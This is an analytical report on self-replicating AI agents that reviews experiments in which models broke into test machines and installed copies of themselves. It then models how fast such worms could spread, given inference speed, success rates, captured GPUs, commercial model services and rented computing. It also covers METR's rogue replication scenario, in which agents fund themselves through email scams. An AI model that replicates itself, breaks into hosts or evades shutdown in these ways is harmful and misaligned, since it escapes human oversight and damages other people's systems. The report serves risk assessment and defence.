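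The differences between the Qwen models are uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 22% to 47% for the 27-billion-parameter model and from about 10% to 33% for the much larger one, and the two models ran in different harnesses. The Claude and GPT models ran in a third harness, in which one agent did the whole job, whereas the Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent. The increase from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 is too large for chance to explain, and those two models ran in the same harness.

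Most failures came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs, but only six ended with a working copy. The largest Qwen model gained control in 30 runs and launched its second agent in 15 of them. Air and colleagues say that later failures usually happened because the agent ran out of room for text or a file transfer timed out. The Toronto-led worm had more trouble breaking in than installing copies. Its targets were harder to break into, it had purpose-built installation tools, and in the main runs it never had to install a model.

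### Three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes

A worm needs copies that can make further copies. To test whether the copies could do this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and used it to attack a new target. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs on the second hop and 6% on the third, again without refusals. The copies gained full control of the target in 94% of second-hop runs and 96% of third-hop runs, compared with 64% on the first hop, so they did not seem to be getting worse at breaking in. They failed mostly when trying to install the next copy.

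Every run on a later hop started from a success on the hop before, so these rates don't measure how often a whole chain would succeed. If the three hops were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would complete all three about once in 900 attempts. A worm that can retry would be much more likely to complete the chain.

The best-known result came from a different setup, in which Air and colleagues rented four machines with GPUs in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three of the machines were targets, each with a different kind of flaw. The researchers gave one prompt to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine and provided no further help. The agent broke into the second machine, then installed and started a copy of itself there, which went on to attack the third. The last copy was running on the fourth machine 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start.

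Each hop took 54 minutes on average, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for a replication. The model in the chain was smaller than the largest one, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes, so each hop required less copying.

This single successful chain shows that continuous replication is possible, but not how often it works. If each hop had the 33% success rate that the same model achieved on the first target, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries.

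### Why one worm took days and the other under an hour

The longest chains in the Toronto-led runs averaged 5.1 links in seven days, or up to 33 hours per link. That is more than 30 times the average hop in the Palisade chain. Several differences in the experiments help explain the gap:

- **Finding a target.** The Palisade agent had the name of its target in the prompt, and the researchers set up each machine so that this name led to the next one. The Toronto-led worm had to scan the network and choose where to attack.
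- **Breaking in.** The Palisade targets had one simple flaw and a login stored where the agent could find it. Many of the Toronto-led targets needed two separate attacks, one to get in and another to gain administrator control, and some needed a password from a different machine.
- **Hardware.** In the Palisade chain, every copy had a data-center GPU to itself. The Toronto-led copies shared about ten slots, so with 20 copies running there was roughly one slot for every two. Their harness also made several model calls for each step of an attack.
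- **Failures.** The Palisade time covers three successes in a row. The Toronto-led clock kept running through about two failures for every new copy, many of them on machines that almost never fell.

The last difference is easy to adjust for roughly. If one in three attempts succeeds and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a Palisade agent would need about 2.7 hours per copy rather than 54 minutes.

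The Palisade agents copied an entire model at every hop, while the Toronto-led worm usually copied only its harness, so the difference in time spent reasoning and waiting for a slot was even larger than the difference in total time. Neither team changed these conditions one at a time, so their results can't show how much each one contributed to the gap.

### Doubts about realism

Outside experts quoted by Live Science thought the Palisade result was less dramatic than it sounded. The researchers had told the models to reproduce, given them tools and pointed them at machines that were vulnerable by design. The instructions matter when assessing whether an AI system might escape on its own initiative, but they matter little for a worm that someone releases deliberately, because that person would supply instructions too.

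The planted flaws are a more serious problem, since they could have inflated the success rates and shortened the attempts. Air and colleagues say much the same about their own work, noting that real web applications rarely leave a machine's login so exposed and that many have defenses the test targets lacked. They also think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU, which their agents never had to do.

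Reactions to the Toronto-led worm were also mixed. David Lie, who knew of the research but was not directly involved, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" and a reason to develop countermeasures sooner. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports that some experts saw no cause for panic.

Zhou and Freeman drew the sharpest criticism for a test in which they gave models a network of eight cloud machines that imitated household Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the copying process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But the devices had an open port that required no login, and they were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution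 Rocky Linux, wrote that nothing in the tests amounted to hacking, agency or self-replication, and that the researchers had arranged the conditions so the models would succeed.

Kurtzer is right that the agents didn't have to break in, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The test still provides some evidence about copying between small devices, which neither of the larger experiments covered. In a separate hardware test, Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes, and breaking into a single machine can take hundreds of model calls.

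### What the two experiments left out

In both experiments, the researchers had put a weakness in every target. On a real network, a worm would also spend inference on machines it can't break into, and it might not be able to identify them until it has tried. The six hardest machines in the Toronto-led network give some idea of what this could cost, but even those had a known way in.

Nobody was defending the machines either, so the experiments do not provide an estimate of the removal rate, which is needed to calculate a reproduction number. The closest they came to testing removal was the accident with the password file, when people missed a copy even though they knew exactly where the worm was.

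The networks were also very small. In a network of 33 machines, a worm begins to run short of easy targets after about a dozen infections, and a chain of three hops leaves no room for growth. Neither experiment could have shown whether infections would keep doubling in a network with thousands of vulnerable machines and more GPUs to capture.

The published times don't separate reasoning from copying files or waiting for a free slot. Guan and colleagues report hundreds of model calls per target but not how long the calls took, and Air and colleagues give a total time for each replication. Any estimate of the inference cost per infection has to use these totals and the number of slots each worm had.

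## From reasoning time to growth rate

The simplest case is a worm whose copies can all run inference whenever they need to, as in the Palisade chain, where each copy had its own GPU. Its growth depends on how long an attempt takes, how often attempts succeed, and how soon a new copy can start attacking. Copies that share a limited supply of inference spread more slowly, so the growth rates here are upper limits for them.

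### Where the time in an attempt goes

An agent alternates between calling its model and waiting for a command, a download or another machine. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) estimates an agent's running time by adding the wait for the model's first token, the length of the output divided by the generation speed, and the waits for tools. A replicating agent must also copy files and start the new copy, so its attempt time is

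*τ* = calls × (reading time + generating time) + tool waits + copying + starting.

Reading and generating take very different amounts of time. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so its reading speed depends mainly on how fast the accelerator calculates. It generates tokens one after another, and for each one the accelerator has to fetch the weights from memory again, so generating speed depends mainly on the memory. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) approximates the two times. For a single request they are

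reading time ≈ 2 · *x* · *m* / *F*

generating time ≈ 2 · *y* · *m* / *B*

where *m* is the number of parameters, *x* the tokens in the prompt, *y* the tokens in the answer, *F* the calculations the accelerator can do per second, and *B* the bytes it can fetch from memory per second.

An A100, for example, can do 312 trillion calculations and fetch 2 trillion bytes per second. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the formulas give about 5,800 tokens per second for reading and 37 for generating, so generating a token takes more than 150 times as long as reading one. Real systems are slower at both.

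Even so, reading could take a lot of time, because an agent resends its whole history to the model with every call. Servers avoid most of this work with a cache, which stores the results of calculations on text the model has already read. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with open-weight models on two H100s. The cache supplied 85% to more than 99% of the input, and generating output took 91% to 99% of the model's time. When 15 agents at a time worked on command-line tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, the model used in the Palisade chain, an average call took about 11.5 seconds, including half a second of reading.

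Long contexts can fill the memory available for the cache. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents from 15 to 20, the share of input found in the cache fell from 99% to 17%, and the average call took about 27 seconds. With 25 agents, it took about 44 seconds. Most of the increase came from slower generation, because the server was also reprocessing old text for other agents.

Splitting the work into many short calls also has drawbacks. In Guan and colleagues' harness, each call gets its own selection of notes, which keeps prompts short but probably leaves less for the cache to reuse. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, found that planning, reflection and judging calls spent most of their time processing their prompts, because the prompts were long, and that calls took longer in the later steps of a task, as the prompts grew.

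More reasoning in each call can also save time overall. On a set of data-analysis tasks, the Gemma model that Yuan and colleagues tested averaged 18 turns with its reasoning mode on and 109 with it off. Without reasoning, it often repeated the same kind of failed edit.

Studies disagree about how much of an agent's time goes to tools. Yuan and colleagues put it at 2% to 29% of running time, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) at 13% to 48%. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that tools and their surroundings took at least as much time as the model in five of ten applications. They point out that the same application can spend most of its time on either the model or tools, depending on which is slow. A worm running on whatever hardware it captures may well have a slow model, so model calls would probably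 take most of its time.

Tool waits also vary widely. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median wait of 1.2 seconds on one web-browsing benchmark, but one wait in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more. A few slow scans or connections could therefore account for most of an agent's waiting time.

The published results don't include how long each part of a replication took. The illustration below shows one way a replication could take 45 minutes, the middle of the range that Air and colleagues report. It assumes a model with 27 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

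| Part of the attempt | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 100 calls of 11.5 seconds | 19 |
| Tool waits | 100 waits of 3 seconds | 5 |
| Copying the model | 54 gigabytes at 600 megabits a second | 12 |
| Installing and starting it | | 9 |
| Total | | 45 |

In this example the model is running for less than half of the attempt. If an attack needed 300 calls of the same length, the calls alone would take 58 minutes.

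### From attempt time to exponential growth

With success probability *p*, an agent needs *τ*/*p* hours on average for each new copy, so it produces copies at a rate of

*λ* = *p* / *τ*.

While targets are plentiful, every new copy attacks at the same rate. The number of agents *I* then grows as d*I*/d*t* = *λI*, so one agent becomes e^(*λt*) agents after *t* hours. This is the early part of the SI curve, with *λ* in place of *K*.

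The Palisade experiments give *τ* = 0.75 hours and, for Qwen3.6-27B, *p* = 0.33. Then *λ* is 0.44 per hour, and the number of agents doubles about every 1.6 hours (ln 2 / 0.44).

This is slightly too fast, because the equation treats success as equally likely at every moment. Some copies in the model produce another copy within minutes, whereas a real agent has to finish an attempt first. If every attempt takes exactly *τ*, the number of agents grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in that time, and the growth rate is

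*r* = ln(1 + *p*) / *τ*.

For the same figures, *r* is 0.38 per hour and the doubling time is 1.8 hours. The two formulas nearly agree when *p* is small and differ more as *p* increases.

### The delay before a new copy can attack

A new copy may not be able to attack at once. It might have to load its model, or search the network for targets, which the Palisade copies didn't need to do. Let *L* be the time between the moment a copy starts running and the moment it begins its first attempt. Only agents that already existed *L* hours ago can be producing copies now, so

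d*I*/d*t* = *λ* · *I*(*t* − *L*).

Suppose the number of agents grows as e^(*rt*). Substituting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(*rt*) gives

*r* = *λ* · e^(−*rL*).

The growth rate *r* appears on both sides of the equation, but it can be found quickly by repeated substitution. With *λ* = 0.44 and *L* = 0.5 hours, starting from *r* = 0.44 gives 0.353, then 0.369, and then settles at about 0.366. The doubling time is about 1.9 hours, compared with 1.6 hours without the delay. The table shows the effect of other delays.

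| Delay *L* | Growth rate *r* (per hour) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 1.6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 0.37 | 1.9 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.32 | 2.2 hours |
| 4 hours | 0.20 | 3.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.07 | 9.3 hours |

Even if a worm waited a full day on each machine, as CodeRedII did, its number of copies would double in less than half a day at this value of *λ*, because each copy would make about ten more per day once it became active.

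Lengthening every attempt slows the worm more than delaying the first attempt by the same amount. Adding half an hour to *τ* instead of *L* raises the doubling time to 2.6 hours, because the agent then loses half an hour on every attempt, including the failed ones.

The 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report already include copying and starting the model, so *L* should contain only the time taken by later steps, to avoid counting copying and startup twice. Those later steps could still take a long time. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, setting up the agent and its working environment took 31% to 48% of total task time.

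### What the example assumes

The formula *λ* = *p*/*τ* assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. If successes take *τ*ₛ and failures take *τ*_f, the average time per new copy is

*τ*ₛ + *τ*_f · (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *p* = 0.33, an agent fails about twice for every success, so the length of failures matters more than the length of successes. In the example without a start-up delay, the doubling time would rise from 1.6 to 2.6 hours if failures took twice as long as successes, and fall to about an hour if they took half as long.

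The evidence on the length of failures is mixed. Of the 32 failed runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 20 ended before the agent found a login for the target. In another 11, Air and colleagues recorded that the agent copied the whole model but never got it running. Those failures probably took about as long as a success. In the command-line tasks that Yuan and colleagues studied, Qwen's failed runs built up much longer contexts than its successful ones, about 79,000 tokens compared with 44,000. A harness can limit this growth by making the agent give up, as the Toronto-led harness did when an attack ran out of steps.

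The 33% also excludes refusals. Counting them lowers *p* to 27%, which would raise the doubling time to 1.9 hours if a refusal took as long as an attempt. Refusals are probably much quicker, so the real effect should be smaller.

The other main assumption, an unlimited supply of suitable targets, can't hold for long. At *λ* = 0.44, infections would multiply by about 39,000 in a day, so a worm that carries its model's weights would need tens of thousands of reachable, vulnerable machines, each with an accelerator large enough for the model.

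Scarce targets would slow the worm well before they ran out, because the agent has to search for them. Suppose one reachable machine in 50 has a suitable accelerator, and checking each machine takes two minutes. The search then adds 100 minutes to an average attempt and raises the doubling time from 1.6 to 5.1 hours. Nobody has measured how long an agent takes to find such targets, so the real search time could be much shorter or longer.

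### Longer attempts or more of them

Because *λ* is *p* divided by *τ*, doubling the success probability has the same effect as halving the attempt time. A start-up delay doesn't change this, since *p* and *τ* affect *r* only through *λ*. If every attempt has a fixed length, halving *τ* helps slightly more than doubling *p*, giving a doubling time of 0.9 hours in the example rather than 1.0. Since *p* can't exceed 1, raising it could at most triple the present *λ*, and *τ* can't fall below the time needed to copy and start the model.

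In practice, *p* and *τ* are linked. An agent that reasons for longer succeeds more often but makes fewer attempts. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how quickly *p* rises with it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

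These budgets involve less generation than their size suggests, because they count input as well as output and an agent sends the same history again and again. If an agent uses 100 input tokens for every output token, which is within the range that Yuan and colleagues measured, and generates 30 tokens a second, it takes about 14 minutes to generate the output in a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four and a half hours for a budget of 50 million.

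When the success probability *p* grows logarithmically with the token budget, fairly short attempts yield the most successes per token. Let *T* be the budget and *T*₀ the smallest budget at which the agent ever succeeds, so that *p* = *b* · ln(*T*/*T*₀) for some constant *b*. Successes per token, *p*/*T*, are highest when ln(*T*/*T*₀) = 1, at a budget about 2.7 times *T*₀.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget gives six times the success rate for 25 times the tokens, or about a quarter as many successes per token. If the success rate follows a logarithmic curve through these two points, successes per token are highest at a budget of about 2.9 million tokens, where only 8% of attempts succeed.

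Some of the time an attempt takes, such as the time spent searching for a target, doesn't depend on its budget. This fixed time makes longer attempts more worthwhile. If it is three times as long as the agent needs to use *T*₀ tokens, the best budget rises from 2.7 to 5 times *T*₀.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured success under different time limits. The agents had to find a flaw in a real program, demonstrate it and repair it, which is a different task from breaking into a machine. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's success rates, assuming that every attempt uses the full time limit.

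| Model | Success in 30 min | 60 min | 90 min | Successes per 100 hours at 30 min | 60 min | 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 28 | 23 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.3% | 15.3% | 20.7% | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 20.8% | 22.6% | 25 | 21 | 15 |

The shortest limit gives the most successes per hour for all four models. The difference is small for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and might nearly disappear if the calculation accounted for successful runs that finished early. For Sonnet 4.5, the last hour added almost no successes.

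An attempt can also be too short. Irregular recommends tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is the monetary equivalent of *W* = *τ*/*p*. AISI found that on difficult tasks the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Shi and colleagues' results show the same pattern for Opus 4.5. If every attempt spends its whole budget, a success costs $100 with a limit of $2 per attempt, $45 with $5, and $52 with $10.

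Some models gain little from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of security challenges, rose with spending, but very unevenly. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget made almost no difference to one model on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve nearly all of its longest short-form cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, which leaves little room for a larger budget to help.

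The case for many short attempts also depends on having new targets. Shi and colleagues found that an agent that failed a task usually failed again on a second try because it made similar mistakes. Giving it a summary of the first try and an explanation of what went wrong raised the overall success rate by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Differences between machines have a similar effect. Suppose each attempt succeeds two times in three on half of a network's machines and never succeeds on the other half. The first attempt on a random machine succeeds one time in three. Only a quarter of the machines that survive it are vulnerable, so a second attempt on a surviving machine succeeds one time in six. An agent keeps its original *p* only if it can move to a new machine instead of retrying old ones.

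Splitting a fixed number of tokens into several short tries at a task sometimes works better than using them all on one long try. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting 10 million tokens into ten separate tries raised average success on a set of command-line tasks from 66% to 72%. Newer models gained less from this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long try. They didn't make this comparison for cyber tasks.

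Harder targets also need longer attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A worm that has already taken the machines with default passwords would have to allow more tokens for each attempt, and *λ* would fall even if its model and hardware stayed the same.

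## Where the computing power comes from, and why it decides the shape of growth

A copy of the worm produces new copies at the rate *p*/*τ* only if it can use an inference slot whenever it needs one. When there are more copies than the slots can serve, the extra copies wait, and the supply of inference limits how fast the worm spreads. If that supply is fixed, the number of infections grows linearly. If the worm adds to the supply by capturing accelerators, the number of infections grows exponentially, though often at a rate far below *p*/*τ*.

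### Fixed and growing supplies

Suppose the worm has *C* slots and keeps all of them busy. Each infection uses *W* slot-hours, so the number of infected hosts, *I*, grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *C* / *W*.

With a fixed *C*, this rate stays constant even if more infected hosts bring more targets within reach. For example, ten slots and a *W* of 3 slot-hours give 3.3 new infections an hour, whether the worm has infected 20 hosts or 20,000.

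Some infected hosts may have accelerators that the worm can use. If a share *g* of new hosts end up supplying inference, and each of those offers *s* slots, an average infection adds *s*·*g* slots. Then

d*C*/d*t* = *s* · *g* · *C* / *W*.

The supply of slots now grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows exponentially at the rate *r* = *s*·*g*/*W*, and infections soon grow at that rate too.

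The worm also needs enough copies to use its slots. With one copy on each infected host, the copies can produce at most *p*·*I*/*τ* new ones per hour, so the full equation takes the smaller of the two limits:

d*I*/d*t* = min(*C*/*W*, *p*·*I*/*τ*).

If every attempt kept a slot busy from start to finish, the two limits would be equal at one copy per slot. But an agent usually spends part of its time waiting for tools and files. In the earlier example of a 45-minute replication, the model ran for 19 minutes, so one slot could serve about 2.4 copies, and *W* would count only those 19 minutes.

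In the long run, the growth rate is the smaller of *s*·*g*/*W* and *p*/*τ*. Each copy in the Palisade chain had its own GPU, so *p*/*τ* was the limit. A worm that finds accelerators on only a few hosts will eventually be limited by *s*·*g*/*W*.

The table compares two worms that each start from one host with ten slots supplied from outside. Each attempt uses one slot for an hour and succeeds one time in three, and targets are plentiful. The first worm never gains a slot, while the second gains five from each new host with an accelerator, which is one in 50.

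| Hours since start | Infected hosts, ten fixed slots | Infected hosts, ten slots plus captured accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27 | 30 |
| 24 | 67 | 94 |
| 48 | 147 | 330 |
| 168 | 547 | 23,000 |

For about the first seven hours, both worms have more slots than copies, and infections double roughly every two hours. After that, the first worm grows linearly, and the second doubles its slots only every 21 hours. Extrapolating from the first seven hours would predict about 3,000 infections after a day, far more than either worm achieves. It is also hard to tell from the first day which worm will be more dangerous.

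### The payback time

The payback time, *W*/(*s*·*g*), is how long a newly infected host must supply inference, on average, to support one further infection. Most hosts may supply none, but a host with an accelerator supplies enough for a new infection every *W*/*s* hours. Only a share *g* of those infections bring in another accelerator, so it takes *W*/(*s*·*g*) hours, on average, to add another host with an accelerator.

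Results from the Toronto-led network allow a rough estimate of *W*. Each run had about ten slots, and the worm took about 120 hours to copy itself to half of the 33 machines. That is about 1,200 slot-hours for 16.5 infections, so *W* was at most about 73 slot-hours. It was probably lower, because each run started with a single copy, which could not have kept ten slots busy. If growth was steady and each infected host used no more than one slot at a time, *W* was at most about 55 slot-hours, although some hosts did run several copies.

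The 30 GPUs in the experiment averaged five slots each, so *s* = 5. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU hosts, and the worm broke into them about as often as into the others, so their share of infections should be close to their share of the network. In a separate test, the agent got a model running on such a host in 68.8% of attempts. This gives *g* = 5/33 × 0.688, or about 0.10, so an average infection would add 0.52 slots. With *W* at its upper limit of 73, the payback time is about 140 hours and the doubling time about four days.

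Guan and colleagues assume that a worm first runs inference on GPU hosts it captured earlier, outside the target network, and gradually shifts to GPUs it captures inside. At these rates, the GPUs captured inside would need about four days to match the ten outside slots.

A one-week run would therefore leave little time for exponential growth to show. If targets were plentiful, a worm using the GPUs it captured would have infected 13 hosts after three days and 45 after seven, compared with 10 and 23 for a worm with a fixed pool. On the 33-machine network, the shortage of easy targets would have hidden much of this acceleration, so the curve could have looked nearly linear even if the worm had been using captured GPUs.

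The next table compares this estimate with two other cases. The Palisade row uses Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a 45-minute attempt, and an assumed one slot per copy. The last row changes only one input from the Toronto-led case, lowering the share of machines with a GPU from 15% to 1%.

| Case | *W* (slot-hours) | Slots added per infection (*s*·*g*) | Payback time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
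| Palisade, a GPU on every target | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Toronto-led, 15% of machines with a GPU | 73 | 0.52 | 140 hours | 4 days |
| Toronto-led, 1% of machines with a GPU | 73 | 0.034 | 88 days | 61 days |

Lengthening the attempt by half an hour would matter in the first case but make almost no difference in the other two. In those two, the share of hosts with accelerators matters far more, and it depends partly on which machines the agent targets. Zhou and Freeman call data-center GPUs "a clear, high-value target", and an agent that looked for them could raise *g* well above their share of all machines, though it would spend more time searching.

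### What happens when people clean the hosts

Removal reduces the supply of slots whenever it takes out a host with an accelerator. If people clean or isolate those hosts at the rate *γ*, then

d*C*/d*t* = (*s*·*g*/*W* − *γ*) · *C*,

and the reproduction number is

*R* = *s*·*g* / (*W*·*γ*).

*R* is the mean time a host stays infected, 1/*γ*, divided by the payback time. A worm that depends entirely on captured hardware dies out if people clean its accelerator hosts in less than the payback time on average. The payback time is 140 hours in the Toronto-led illustration, or about 70 if the true *W* is half the upper limit, and 2.3 hours in the Palisade case.

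Cleaning the other hosts does much less to slow the worm while slots are scarce. It reduces the number of copies waiting for a slot and may cut off a route to new targets, but the worm still has as much inference as before. Defenders who count infected machines could therefore see good progress while *R* stayed the same.

The formula for early extinction also applies only to accelerator hosts, not to all infected hosts. If *R* is 2 and the worm holds three accelerator hosts, the chance that it dies out is (1/2)³, or one in eight, even if it has infected hundreds of other machines. When a network has only two or three model servers, luck plays a large part in the outcome.

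This is a reason to doubt Guan and colleagues' claim that their worm has no single point of failure. They write that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines, but the copies could do so only while some source of inference remained. Losing every model server would stop the worm unless its copies could also use slots outside the network.

An outside pool changes the result. Suppose the worm has *C*₀ slots that nobody on the network can remove, and *R* is below 1. Each outside slot funds some captured slots, those fund fewer, and so on, and the total settles at

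*C* = *C*₀ / (1 − *R*).

In the Toronto-led illustration, with ten outside slots and a mean cleaning time of 70 hours, *R* is 0.5 and the total is 20 slots. Those 20 slots would produce 6 or 7 new infections a day while the outside pool lasted and targets remained. The number of machines infected at any one time would level off at about 19, because people would be cleaning machines as fast as the worm infected new ones, but the total ever infected would keep rising at a steady rate.

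"Outside" depends on where one draws the boundary. For a single company, the pool might be captured servers at a university, which the company can't clean but someone else can. If the boundary includes every captured machine, those servers have a removal rate too, and the worm needs an *R* above 1 across all the networks it occupies. The exception is a pool with no captured machines, such as hardware the attacker owns or rents.

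### Captured GPU servers

Captured servers with data-center GPUs are the best source of computing power for a worm that carries its own model, because they are fast and each can serve several copies of the worm. Guan and colleagues ran their experiments on A100 and RTX PRO 6000 cards, two classes of GPU which they say have shipped in the millions over the past four years. But *g* depends on how many of these cards are in machines that an agent could reach and break into, and shipment figures are weak evidence of that.

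Older hardware would also count toward the computing power available to agents. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a $1,042 home-built computer with three used data-center GPUs, which ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 100 tokens per second. A $5,399 Mac Studio was slightly faster with short contexts but slower with contexts of 64,000 tokens or more.

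A Qwen3.6 model of the same size made a working copy of itself in 13% of the Palisade runs. So retired servers and expensive desktop computers could supply useful inference, as well as current data-center machines. Estimates of *g* based only on new GPUs would be too low.

### Small devices

Household devices far outnumber GPU servers but are far slower. In their October 2026 report for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman estimated that replicators running on such devices may be only months away, and pointed out that these could not be shut off from any central point.

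Memory is the first obstacle. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that each Android TV box in the hardware test cost about $55 and had only 4 gigabytes of memory. The researchers therefore had to split the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, across 15 boxes. Together the boxes cost about $825 and produced 0.39 tokens per second. The machine with three used GPUs cost about a quarter more and ran a somewhat larger model roughly 250 times as fast.

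At that speed, the payback time is very long. Suppose an attempt needs 40,000 tokens of output, about what the model would generate in the earlier 45-minute example, and one attempt in three succeeds. Generating the output takes 28 hours, so *W* is about 85 slot-hours, even if reading the prompts takes no time. It takes 15 boxes to supply one slot, so *s* is 1/15. If every infected device is a suitable box, the payback time is about 53 days.

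People rarely check a TV box for malware, so it might stay infected for a year. Dividing 365 days by 53 gives an *R* of about 7, which would make the worm slow but very hard to eliminate. However, a model split across 15 boxes needs all of them. If each box stays infected for a year on average, the first will drop out after about 24 days. If the worm can't replace the missing piece, the group stops working before it has paid for itself, and *R* is only about 0.5.

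A model that fits on one device avoids this problem and gives each device a slot of its own. If infections doubled every three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's forecast, the payback time would be a little over four days. But a model small enough for such a device makes more mistakes. In an informal test, Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 768-megabyte Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model followed its rules for controlling three household devices, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list and didn't exist. This is weak evidence about hacking, but an agent that invents devices will probably waste many of its attempts to hack a network.

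Zhou and Freeman found the same weakness in larger models. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. They estimated that if progress continued at its historical rate, small models would match GLM-5.2, the larger model that succeeded in their copying test, by the end of 2026. Saxton quotes their assessment of where things stood in October: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

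One of their results bears on *W*. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. That would cut the number of setup attempts per success almost in half. The equations above treat *W* as constant, but it could fall as a worm spreads if the worm passes on what it has learned. Harder targets would raise *W*, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

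### Commercial model services

A harness-only replicator can leave the model where it is and either pay for access or use someone else's access. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax argues that this kind of replication is much easier than copying a model. The argument is about agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files describing the agent, plus an open-source framework that sends requests to a language model.

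*Personality Self-Replicators* puts an agent's text files at about 50 kilobytes, while the largest model in the Palisade experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. Nolan reports that some of the strongest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would take 11 hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and few machines outside a data center could run it. AI companies have also begun to guard against the theft of their models' weights, whereas an agent can usually read its own text files.

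A large provider has far more slots than a young outbreak could use, so access, rather than hardware, would limit growth. If each new copy had a working account, infections could grow at *p*/*τ*, as in the Palisade chain, but the infected computers would not need GPUs. If all the copies shared one account with a usage cap, the cap would act as a fixed pool and growth would be linear. A host whose owner pays for a model service could add to the supply, as a host with an accelerator would, until the owner or the provider noticed.

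Relying on a provider also makes this design vulnerable. Each request the provider refuses is a failed attempt, which raises *W*, and each account it closes is a removal. A provider that recognizes the replicator's requests can close every account making them on the same day, which would take *C* to zero however large *R* had been. The SIR model doesn't capture this because it assumes that people clean hosts independently, one at a time.

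The replicator could survive this by moving to another provider or to an open-weight model, and if many different versions were already in circulation, some probably would. Their success would depend on the new model, because breaking into machines takes long sequences of steps, and the best commercial models have been better at these than anything an attacker can download. A few companies are therefore in a strong position to stop a first wave, though their advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. An agent that moves to an open-weight model also needs somewhere to run it, so its growth again depends on *s*·*g*/*W*.

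A copied set of text files may no longer be the same agent when a different model reads it. This hardly matters for an outbreak, as long as the new model keeps copying the files.

### Rented computing and METR's threat model

An agent could also pay for its hardware. METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, examined this possibility in its 2024 rogue replication threat model, in which no person or organization controls the agents. The agents would earn money, for instance through email scams against businesses, and spend it on renting or buying accelerators to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large, and thought the authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread across many hidden sites.

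These agents can multiply without breaking into anything, so their growth depends on money rather than on *W*. If a slot earns more per hour than it costs, the agents can rent more slots with the surplus, and the population can grow exponentially. Once they compete for the same victims or customers, an extra slot earns less, and the population levels off where earnings just cover the rent. The number of slots is then total hourly earnings divided by the hourly rent per slot.

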